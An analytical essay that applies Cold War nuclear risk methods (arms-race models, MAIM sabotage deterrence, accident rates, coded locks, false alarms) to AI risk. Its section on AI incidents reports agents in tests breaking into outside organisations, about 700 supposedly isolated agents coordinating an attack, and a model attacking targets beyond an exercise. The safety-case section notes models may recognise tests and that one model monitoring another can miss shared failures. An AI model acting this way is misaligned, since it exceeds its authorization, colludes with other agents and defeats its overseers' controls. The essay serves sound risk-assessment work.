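A team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to cut corners in these two races, because luck will probably affect who wins more than a small cut in safety could. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance. When teams know everyone's capability, the result depends on the gap between them. Two teams that discover they are nearly level will each cut safety to get ahead, but a team that discovers it has a long lead has room to be careful, which is why the danger drops at the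 last step in race B. The claim about information therefore holds for the first step in both races, but for the second step only in some races. Canavan's nuclear case was similar, in that neither side was willing to fight while it was unsure who would go first.

Adding teams raises the risk more. If five teams enter race A knowing nothing, the safety level falls from 1 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 60 percent.

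Later researchers changed the assumptions. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues let developers copy whichever strategy was most successful. When the race could be won quickly, developers who ignored safety tended to win, and society was worse off. But developers' and society's interests conflicted only under some combinations of risk and timing, and rules that applied in every case could do harm by slowing useful work. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modelled a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology with a follower that agrees to stop racing.

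The models make some doubtful simplifications. They generally treat safety purely as a handicap, although a system that obeys its operators is also easier to sell. The 2013 model allows only one race and one winner. It also assumes that every team knows how risky its own system is, which no AI developer can claim to know. If teams had to estimate that risk, the most optimistic team would tend to win, so the true danger would be higher than in the table.

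Nuclear analysts also faced the problem of having more than two competitors. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, an article in *Management Science*, extends the nuclear calculation to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form. Companies make the calculation even harder for AI, because a government may not control the teams racing on its side.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

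In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines MAIM as a regime in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

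Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that a state that gets far ahead may be able to dominate the others if it keeps control of its system, and may endanger everyone if it doesn't. In their view, its rivals have reason to stop the project either way. They could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the major powers were already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they recommended that governments make clear what they would attack and when, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection.

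The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. A government whose submarines would survive can therefore wait to confirm that the attack happened. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its system, so a government that waits may lose its chance. By Kent's standard that is a weakness, because it rewards whoever acts early.

Well-protected missiles make a nuclear balance more stable, but MAIM requires each side's data centres to stay exposed, as cities were in the Cold War. A state that hardens or hides its data centres weakens the deterrent, as missile defences did. The worst case may again be partway between exposed and protected, when sabotage would work this year but might not next year.

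Critics have mainly questioned how much a rival can see and how much sabotage would achieve. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised such doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), as did Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). AI improves gradually, so no obvious moment marks a bid for dominance. An attack on a data centre might delay a project by only months and still start a war. Jason Ross Arnold added in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments watching chips and buildings could miss a breakthrough in software, or attack a project that was no threat.

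Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact thresholds, and that a project of this size would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. They said states could also declare a red line, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. They added that critics needed to propose a better alternative, because states that feared a rival's project would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy.

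The last point is persuasive as a prediction of what states will be tempted to do. Governments have sabotaged weapons programmes before. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have damaged Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, but the Iranian programme continued. Sabotage that only delays a rival gives it a reason to hide the next attempt, and a better-hidden project is harder for anyone to check for safety. MAIM's supporters have yet to show that it would be stable.

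### Whether danger from one's own system restrains

In principle, the risk of losing control of an AI could restrain its developer more reliably than the threat of nuclear retaliation restrains a state, because the danger does not depend on a rival's decision to retaliate. Nobody has to make a threat or convince the developer that it is serious.

The race model helps show when a developer gains by moving first. Suppose a developer can either cut corners and certainly win, at some risk of disaster, or hold back and let a careful rival win safely. Its own victory is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. With an enmity of 0.2, the rival's victory is worth 0.8, so the developer will hold back if its own risk exceeds 20 percent. With an enmity of 1, the rival's victory is worth nothing, and the developer will race at any risk short of certain disaster. If it also thinks the rival's system has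 a 30 percent chance of disaster, then even at an enmity of 0.2 the rival's victory is worth only 0.56, and the developer will accept a risk of up to 44 percent. Distrust of a rival's safety work can therefore make a developer much more willing to risk disaster itself.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that a system powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be powerful enough to provoke a war or escape control, so governments that understood this would prefer mutual restraint to winning. The main obstacle would then be trust, because each government would stop if it were confident that the other had stopped. But the argument depends on both governments believing in a danger that experts still dispute.

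Nuclear leaders had less room than AI developers to doubt the danger. They had photographs of Hiroshima and films of tests, and any general could explain what a warhead would do to Moscow or Washington. Even so, Milne found that they kept hoping to escape their vulnerability. AI developers have more room for hope, because the danger is a disputed probability and, unlike the danger from Soviet warheads, seems to shrink with their own skill. An engineer can easily believe that her team will be the one to keep its system under control.

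Fear of one's own system does have an advantage that nuclear deterrence lacked, because a developer that becomes convinced of the danger can slow down or add safeguards without waiting for a rival to agree. Convincing evidence from one laboratory may also worry the others. An assessor who wants to know whether that fear is restraining anyone should look for behaviour that risks losing ground, such as delaying a release or cancelling a training run when a rival was close behind. A developer with a long lead gives up little by being careful, so its caution is weaker evidence that fear is restraining it.

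## Estimating the chance of accidents and unauthorized use

By 1958 the United States had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons, and none had ever exploded by accident or without authorization. Analysts therefore had to estimate the chance of something that had not happened.

### Iklé's study

Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, studied the risk of an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation with a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, and a statistician, Albert Madansky. Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, dates their study to 15 October 1958 and describes it as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. They doubted that the absence of such detonations so far was very reassuring, because the arsenal was growing fast and the Air Force was starting to keep loaded bombers ready to take off.

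Cold War analysts began their reasoning about accidents with exposure, or how often crews handled weapons. Each time a crew moves, tests or loads a weapon, there is a tiny chance of disaster, so the yearly risk for the whole arsenal is roughly that chance multiplied by the number of handlings. The American stockpile grew from about 7,300 weapons in 1958 to about 18,600 in 1960. Suppose, for illustration, that crews handle each weapon 50 times a year and that one handling in 100 million sets off a nuclear explosion. The yearly risk is then about 0.4 percent for the 1958 stockpile and 0.9 percent for the 1960 one. If keeping weapons on alert also doubled the number of handlings and made each one ten times as dangerous, the yearly risk for the 1960 stockpile would rise to about 17 percent. Years of safe handling under the old conditions would not have revealed this increase.

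A clean record also proves less than it seems to, even if conditions never change. Suppose each of 30,000 weapons has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding by accident in any year. Over 30 years that makes 900,000 weapon-years and 0.9 expected explosions, so:

chance of at least one explosion = 1 − e^(−0.9) = 59 percent

Suppose the 900,000 weapon-years pass without an explosion. The highest risk that still leaves a 5 percent chance of such a run is about 3.3 in a million per weapon per year. At that risk, the country should have expected three explosions. The clean record rules out a risk of one in 100,000, but it is consistent with any risk from three in a million down to practically zero.

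This arithmetic doesn't apply to deliberate misuse. Suppose a weapon has four switches, and each fails by chance one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together one time in 100 million. But a technician who knows the weapon and wants to set it off doesn't have to wait for the switches to fail by chance. Thousands of safe handlings by loyal crews are little evidence of what a disturbed or disloyal person would do. Each new base also brought more people into contact with the weapons.

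Iklé therefore wanted safeguards that did not depend on everyone being sane and loyal. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces his account, in which he recalls recommending coded locks on the weapons and two people at critical controls. The study also called for more sensors inside warheads, to keep them from firing outside the conditions of an authorized attack.

Sandia Corporation engineers reached similar conclusions three years later in *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961). They rated the risk from spontaneous equipment faults as extremely low compared with other hazards, and the risk from fires and crashes as fairly small but never negligible. Human behaviour was the major factor they understood least, and they warned that measures against mistakes would not necessarily stop someone acting on purpose. They recommended cutting details from the training manuals, which explained the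 insides of weapons more fully than crews needed. They also asked for one central office to collect data on exposures to risk as well as accidents, since nobody could calculate an accident rate without both.

### How much risk to accept

Iklé's study left open how small the risk had to be. The US Army had proposed an answer in 1955, and the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) describes and extends it. A joint military organisation at Sandia Base, not the Sandia laboratory, issued the 1957 document, which is often called the Sandia report.

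The Army's analysts listed major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years and matched each with the nuclear yield that would have done similar damage. They then plotted how often catastrophes of each size had occurred. Since the nation had survived these disasters, they reasoned, it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. Their peacetime limits were:

| Yield of the weapon | Acceptable accidental explosions per year | Equivalent to one in |
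|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years |

Together, the limits allow about one accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years, or a 45 percent chance of at least one in a decade. Most would be under a kiloton. The 1957 report called this rate too high and proposed a stricter limit for the smallest weapons.

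They also noticed that the military's safety requirements usually covered only random faults in components. They estimated that the risk from human error was ten times the risk from such faults, but admitted that this was based on limited knowledge and educated guesswork. They proposed a design goal that the chance of a weapon exploding by accident, from all causes combined, be less than one in 10 million over its roughly ten years in service.

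But they relaxed the goal where it would make a weapon "militarily unusable". For a ready weapon of more than 10 kilotons, they would accept one chance in 50,000, which is 200 times higher, even though ready weapons were the most likely to be in a crash. They assumed that a tenth of the stockpile would be ready. In an illustrative stockpile of 30,000 such weapons, the 3,000 ready ones would account for about 96 percent of the permitted risk.

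The cryptographer Martin Hellman criticized the figures more than half a century later in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. He assumed that the Army had wanted nuclear accidents to kill no more Americans in an average year than natural disasters did, or about 500. If a bomb of more than 10 megatons exploded once in 100,000 years, it would have to kill 50 million people, a third of the population, to reach that average. He called that toll ridiculously high and suspected sloppy work. He also thought ten years was far too short a period over which to promise safety.

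A closer reading resolves much of the first puzzle. According to the 1957 report, the peacetime limits were only about a tenth of the natural disaster rate. This lowers the deaths implied by Hellman's method to 5 million, which is high but conceivable for a huge bomb near a large city. His complaint about the ten years is fair.

More seriously, the comparison with natural disasters ignores how people and governments would react to a nuclear accident. The officers recognized most of this problem themselves. They expected people to accept an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, but to blame "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists for a nuclear accident. They also warned that the United States might mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate, or that an enemy might take advantage of the confusion. A hurricane carries no such risk, so any limit that counts only the deaths from the explosion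 itself is too generous.

Hellman has applied the same standard to nuclear war. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, he calculated that to meet it, the risk of a full-scale war would have to be about one in 200,000 a year, and he estimated the actual risk at 100 to perhaps 1,000 times that. His estimate is open to dispute, but the risk would exceed the standard even if the estimate were much too high.

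How much risk is acceptable also depends on what people hope to gain by taking it. According to a history quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), President Kennedy's more hawkish advisers in the Cuban missile crisis favoured whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster. The doves wanted to minimise the risk of nuclear war, even if the missiles might stay.

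The 1957 figures were never binding, and a note at the front of the report said that publication did not mean approval. In 1968 the Pentagon adopted a firmer standard. A weapon could have no more than one chance in a billion of exploding during its lifetime under normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in any single accident. Even a million accidents would be too few to confirm that a weapon meets the second limit. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how the weapons laboratories now try to show that a weapon is safe by combining tests and computer models with design features.

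### What the accidents show

The Pentagon lists 32 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the list with comments. The Pentagon's definition of an accident included fires, explosions of a weapon's conventional explosive, radioactive contamination, and lost or stolen weapons.

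Even if all 32 accidents had been fair tests of whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion, they would rule out only a chance above about 9 percent per accident. Many were not. At the time of the early accidents, crews usually kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule, and in 11 of the first 12 accidents the capsule was outside the weapon or absent. The conventional explosive went off in six of those 12, but no nuclear explosion could have followed.

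In January 1958, a bomber carrying a nuclear weapon set up for a strike burned for seven hours at Sidi Slimane, an American air base in Morocco. Plutonium melted into the runway, according to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013).

By then designers were sealing the nuclear material permanently inside new weapons, which made the weapons quicker to use. Sandia's engineers wrote in 1961 that keeping the material in separate capsules had essentially guaranteed peacetime safety. The safety of the new weapons depended on their design instead, so much of the clean record came from a kind of weapon that the military was replacing.

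Safety measures could also contribute to accidents. In May 1957, as a B-36 bomber was coming in to land near Albuquerque, a crew member was removing the pin that locked its bomb in place. This was standard procedure so that the crew could drop the bomb in an emergency. According to Sandia, he touched an exposed release cable. The bomb fell through the closed bomb bay doors, and its conventional explosive made a crater 25 feet across, about a third of a mile from Sandia Base. The officers there issued their report on acceptable risks four months later.

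The best-known case is from January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to Elise Rowan's chapter in Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), one of the bombs had four safety switches. One switch broke in the crash, two stopped protecting the bomb when the aircraft came apart, and only the fourth was left to prevent a nuclear explosion.

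Most known accidents defeated only one or two safeguards. The Goldsboro accident shows why an analyst can't simply multiply the safeguards' failure rates. If each of the four switches failed independently one time in 100, the chance of three particular switches failing together would be one in a million. But one violent event disabled all three, so the remaining protection depended on the last switch alone.

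The list is also incomplete, although its compilers believed they had found everything. Sandia's 1961 table includes two accidents that the Pentagon's list omits, the mistaken release of a bomb in Alaska in May 1952 and another at a California base in December 1957. Perhaps the compilers left them out because the bombs suffered too little damage. Before 1958 the services had no formal system for reporting accidents. Wider definitions produce higher totals. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, mention some 50 known weapon failures by the early 1960s.

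### Fault trees and near misses

In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories developed a better way to reason about rare failures while studying the launch system of the Minuteman missile. An analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards, drawing a tree of the events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies probabilities where several things must all go wrong and adds them, if they are small, where any one is enough. Analysts get the probabilities from tests of individual parts, so they can estimate the risk of a disaster before one happens.

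The estimate is only as good as the tree used to calculate it. Rowan explains that analysts may leave out a way for the system to fail, or treat failures as independent when a fire or crash would cause them together. Human choices are even harder to estimate. She notes that the National Academies advised against relying on such methods to improve security at nuclear weapons sites, because nobody could give good probabilities for the possible attacks. Iklé had faced the same difficulty with deliberate misuse half a century earlier.

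RAND researchers have drawn simple fault trees showing how the United States or Russia might start a war by misreading events. They found that the US government did not consistently use any method to assess this risk.

Near misses are another source of evidence. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) described 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and collected 60 historical incidents, one of them the use of nuclear weapons in the Second World War. They declined to calculate a probability because historians disagree sharply about how close the other incidents came to nuclear war.

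A rough calculation shows why they were right to hold back. Fifty-nine near misses in about 70 years is a little under one a year. If one such incident in 1,000 leads to war, we should expect a war about once in 1,200 years, but if one in 50 does, we should expect one about every 60 years. The historical record doesn't show which figure is closer. Still, Hellman argues that even an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would help, because if the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, a child born today would more likely than not live to see one.

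Bennett's *Historical Case Study* takes a more modest approach, using close calls to learn how disasters might happen and to set a minimum for the risk. The true number of close calls is presumably higher than the number known, because the people involved have strong reasons to hide their mistakes. Bennett's approach seems the best use of the evidence, since a close call can reveal a faulty switch or procedure even when nobody can say how close it came to disaster.

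### Whether careful organisations can prevent accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard their operators try to prevent them. These systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Adding a backup may not help, because it makes the system more complex.

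Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley were more optimistic. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Their leaders put safety first, crews rehearsed constantly, and people reported small mistakes so that others could learn from them. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck could stop a landing.

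The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces' spotless record seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but in the archives he found many more dangerous incidents than he had expected. In 1968, for example, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland. The aircraft was there to watch an early-warning radar station, so that commanders could tell a broken telephone line from a Soviet attack on the station. If one of the bombs had exploded close to the radar, the accident would have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

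Sagan has the better case for the 1950s and 1960s, when secrecy and career worries kept people from sharing the lessons of their mistakes. But the military did learn some things. It ended round-the-clock bomber flights in 1968, partly because of the Thule crash, and designers later built switches meant to stay safe in a fire or crash. Bennett points out that airlines and anaesthetists have greatly reduced their accidents by studying incidents, which are common and easy to recognise in their fields. Careful organisations can therefore prevent many accidents, but only if they find out about minor ones.

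### Counting AI incidents

AI developers had several serious incidents to study in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, going back to April.

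These cases combine hazards that Sandia's engineers listed separately. People made mistakes in setting up or containing the tests, and the AI systems then did things that nobody had authorized. Iklé's warning about insiders applies because a system looking for a way around a barrier will not fail at random.

In principle, exposure is easier to count for AI than it was for bombs. A developer's computers can log every training run, every test and every action an agent takes, whereas the Air Force could only guess how often its crews handled each weapon. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in a million goes badly wrong, a developer would need about three million runs without such a failure, which is expensive but possible. But nobody can count the runs of an open model that strangers have downloaded, or of a stolen one.

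Counting the failures is harder because developers can discover or disclose them late. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked on 11–13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its earliest case about three months after it happened. A developer's count of incidents may therefore be too low on any given day, and a developer with poor monitoring will appear to have the safest systems.

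An assessor also cannot treat each agent as a separate trial. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1 percent chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join, and it would be practically impossible for 700 to do so. As at Goldsboro, the failures were not independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same choices and these agents could also influence one another. An assessor should count the Hugging Face attack as one event in one large test, rather than as 700 failures or 500 successes.

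The bigger problem is that the system keeps changing. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside the exercise without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessor who relied on the earlier figure would have underestimated the newer model's rate by a factor of nearly five. Past runs can show that a problem exists, but a clean record with one model is weak evidence about a more capable one, just as safe handling of bombs with separate capsules was weak evidence about sealed ones.

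Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The legal definition focuses on death, injury and models that deceive their developers, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. Developers also don't have to report how many runs took place. Airlines can compare accidents with millions of flights. To calculate a similar rate for AI, a regulator would need the number of runs, the access each system had, and the smaller failures that caused no harm.

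### Thresholds and safety cases

The leading developers set limits mostly on what a system can do rather than on the probability of disaster. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels that call for stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and said it would let only a small group of testers use those abilities in full. Developers can use such thresholds to decide when to do more, but the thresholds don't measure how much risk is left afterwards, whereas the officers of 1957 wrote down a number that others could challenge.

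The Army's method could produce a numerical limit on the risk of losing control of AI. If a loss of control would kill a million Americans, and the country would tolerate 500 expected deaths a year, the limit would be one such event in 2,000 years. But the method needs an estimate of the deaths, which nobody has for AI, and it would not count deaths in other countries.

Rivalry can also loosen a limit. The 1957 report accepted a much higher risk for ready weapons because the United States had to be able to retaliate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to the news site Semafor, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is understandable in both cases, but the risk rises when competition is closest.

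Some researchers want AI developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear power stations and oil platforms already write them. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments a developer might make. The developer might argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave well even if it could cause one.

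The argument that a system is unable to cause harm is the easiest of these to test, but it stops holding as systems improve. Developers who rely on controls have to assume that the system may be working against those controls, so they need skilled people to try to break them. The argument that a system will behave well is the hardest to prove, because the system may recognise when it is being tested.

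A safety case can also be written as a formality, without testing whether the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A reviewer of an AI safety case should therefore look for a single event that would defeat several safeguards at once. For instance, if a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may miss the same problems, and the second safeguard may add little protection.

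## Examining how each side controls its weapons

The chance of an unauthorized or mistaken launch depends on who can fire a weapon, how quickly they can do it and who can stop them. American assessors had to study these controls in Soviet forces as well as their own, because a launch by a Soviet officer who had misread a radar screen could have killed as many Americans as one that Brezhnev ordered.

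### Always and never

Both countries wanted weapons that would always work when a leader gave the order and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because most steps towards one goal make the other harder to achieve.

Suppose a coded lock on each weapon stops 99 percent of unauthorized attempts to use it but jams one time in 100 when a real order arrives. In a war, about ten weapons in a force of 1,000 would fail, which a president might consider acceptable for the added security. But if the enemy's first missiles kill everyone who knows the code, the lock disables all 1,000. Giving the code to more people reduces that risk but makes a leak or a rogue officer more likely.

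### Locks, pairs and screening

In 1958 Fred Iklé recommended coded locks for nuclear weapons. Late in 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. Agnew recalled allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, with a lone young American sentry as the only sign of American control. What the visitors saw strengthened Iklé's case. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces.

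The early locks had four-digit codes, so a thief with enough time could have tried all 10,000 combinations. Engineers later lengthened the codes and made the locks disable the weapon after a few wrong tries. With a six-digit code and ten tries, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), whose weapons stayed in American hands, was less keen on coded locks. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later studied command systems, wrote that SAC had set its missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay an order. The Air Force has denied that crews ever used such a code. American missile submarines had no coded locks throughout the Cold War because the Navy feared that a submarine might never receive the code.

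Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the equipment that fires it. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers had to turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A second centre normally had to send the same command, and the other centres in the squadron could block a launch that one centre started alone.

Launch crews need working communications with their missiles to detect and cancel an unauthorized launch. In October 2010, a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with its 50 missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. Bruce Blair pointed out that the crews had also lost this ability.

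The armed services also screened people. In the mid-1970s, about 120,000 Americans held jobs that required certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, and the services removed roughly 5,000 of them a year for drug use, drinking, negligence, mental illness and other reasons. If one person in 25 is unfit, the chance that two people picked at random are both unfit is one in 625. The real risk was probably higher, because colleagues who take drugs together may also work the same shift.

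Neither country let the people who ran its warning sensors fire its missiles. In the United States, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) judged whether an attack was under way, SAC controlled the bombers and ICBMs, and a launch normally needed an order from the president, who could give it without anyone's agreement. The Soviet supreme commander had less freedom. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, he could not send launch codes until the command system had received a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he would have needed the defence minister's help, because the two of them had to order the General Staff to create the signal by hand.

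### The paired studies of command and warning

In the summer of 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger asked for a history of the strategic arms competition from 1945 to 1972, partly to test theories about what had driven it. The Pentagon's Chief Historian divided the work into eight studies. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, took on the study of command, control and warning.

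*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) covered the American side. A companion volume on the Soviet side appeared separately because it relied heavily on secret intelligence. The American volume traced several practical tasks over the period: keeping track of weapons, detecting an attack, sending launch orders, learning what the strikes had achieved, and doing all of this during and after a nuclear attack. An assessor could ask how well either country performed each task.

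In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command expected to need 45 days to go to war, but by the early 1960s it had 15 minutes. Wainstein and colleagues found that senior officials paid attention to command systems after a Soviet advance and then lost interest, usually before solving the main problems. By the early 1970s almost every part of the American warning and command system was vulnerable. A well-planned Soviet attack on it might have prevented the United States from retaliating, and extra spending never seemed to make the system's survival more certain.

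They also emphasized how reluctant presidents had been to let anyone else decide to use nuclear weapons. But records released later show that Eisenhower had authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. He accepted some risk of unauthorized use to make retaliation more certain.

The preface credits the Chief Historian with directing the project and does not mention Andrew Marshall's office, so it is unclear how much the office used the results. Marshall was certainly interested in the same question, whether each country simply reacted to the other. He had doubted it in 1972, and Wainstein and colleagues also doubted it for command systems. They made an exception for warning systems, which the United States had built entirely in response to the Soviet forces it expected.

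In *U.S. and Soviet Strategic Command and Control*, a net assessment, Navy lieutenant Lippold (1989) observed that Soviet planners designed their system for war from the start, while American systems had mostly developed as people fixed faults in earlier ones.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD handled possible attacks in stages, bringing in more senior people at each one. After a run of false alarms, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted how often each stage had occurred.

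| Stage | Who took part | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

Officers examined a possible threat about twice a week. One of the four threat assessments followed a real Soviet training launch, and another began when a radar misidentified a falling piece of a rocket as a submarine-launched missile. NORAD's own computers caused the other two.

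On 9 November 1979 the warning system's screens showed a large Soviet attack. *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, states that the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. Bomber crews prepared to take off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers checked the raw satellite data and called the radar stations, neither of which showed an attack. After six minutes they decided that no immediate action was needed. Popular accounts blame a training tape loaded by mistake. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown later attributed the alarm to improper test procedures, which may refer to the same mistake.

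The alarm of 3 June 1980 was stranger. At 2:26 a.m. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and the number soon jumped to 200. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD was supposed to be the source of these figures, but its own screens showed nothing. Later, screens in the Pentagon's command centre showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly landed.

A faulty chip had caused the false alert. NORAD constantly sent out messages to check that its lines were open. These had the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and on 6 June the false attack reappeared. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that a new software check had failed to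 catch the error, but he did not mention that NORAD had been trying to reproduce it.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says a call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on 9 November with a report of a Soviet attack. But that day's alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time. A night-time call fits the 3 June alarm better, if it happened as people remember it.

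Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to war in June. Their case is convincing, because SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from satellites and some radars, and within minutes everyone could see that no sensor had detected a missile. Hart and Goldwater were less sure that the staff could have handled a real attack during such confusion. On 3 June the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as an ICBM takes to arrive. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

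Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore a real one. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a screen showing what it was sending to others. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

A Soviet alarm in September 1983 was harder to dismiss because the satellite was working properly. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty reported a false alarm, partly on instinct and partly because he doubted that the United States would attack with only five. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that the result might have been very different with another officer on duty. Soviet procedures are slightly more reassuring, because the "missile attack" signal normally required radar confirmation.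 If that rule applied in 1983, the radars would have found nothing.

### Vulnerable commanders and launch on warning

In the early 1980s several American scholars argued that commanders and their communications were easier to destroy than the weapons. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution wrote in 1981 that fewer than 100 well-aimed warheads could leave American forces without central control. Blair argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that nothing else matters if command and control fails.

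Both countries therefore had a reason to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. If they waited, they might lose the missiles, the people who could order their use, or both. In the earlier example of an attack on 1,000 silos, launching on warning would have let the defender fire the roughly 624 missiles it lost. But the policy also risked starting a war over a false alarm.

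The decision would also have been very rushed. Suppose officers need eight minutes to detect and assess an attack, and crews need seven to receive an order and launch. If the warheads take 30 minutes to arrive, the president has 15 minutes to decide. If a submarine near the coast can hit Washington in ten minutes, the president has no time to decide.

Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), was more concerned about how the two systems would affect each other. Each country used sensors to watch the other's forces, so an alert on one side could set off an alert on the other. Commanders on alert would also remove some of their peacetime safeguards, for example by releasing codes or loading bombs. He compared the danger to that of 1914, when each army's mobilisation alarmed its neighbours.

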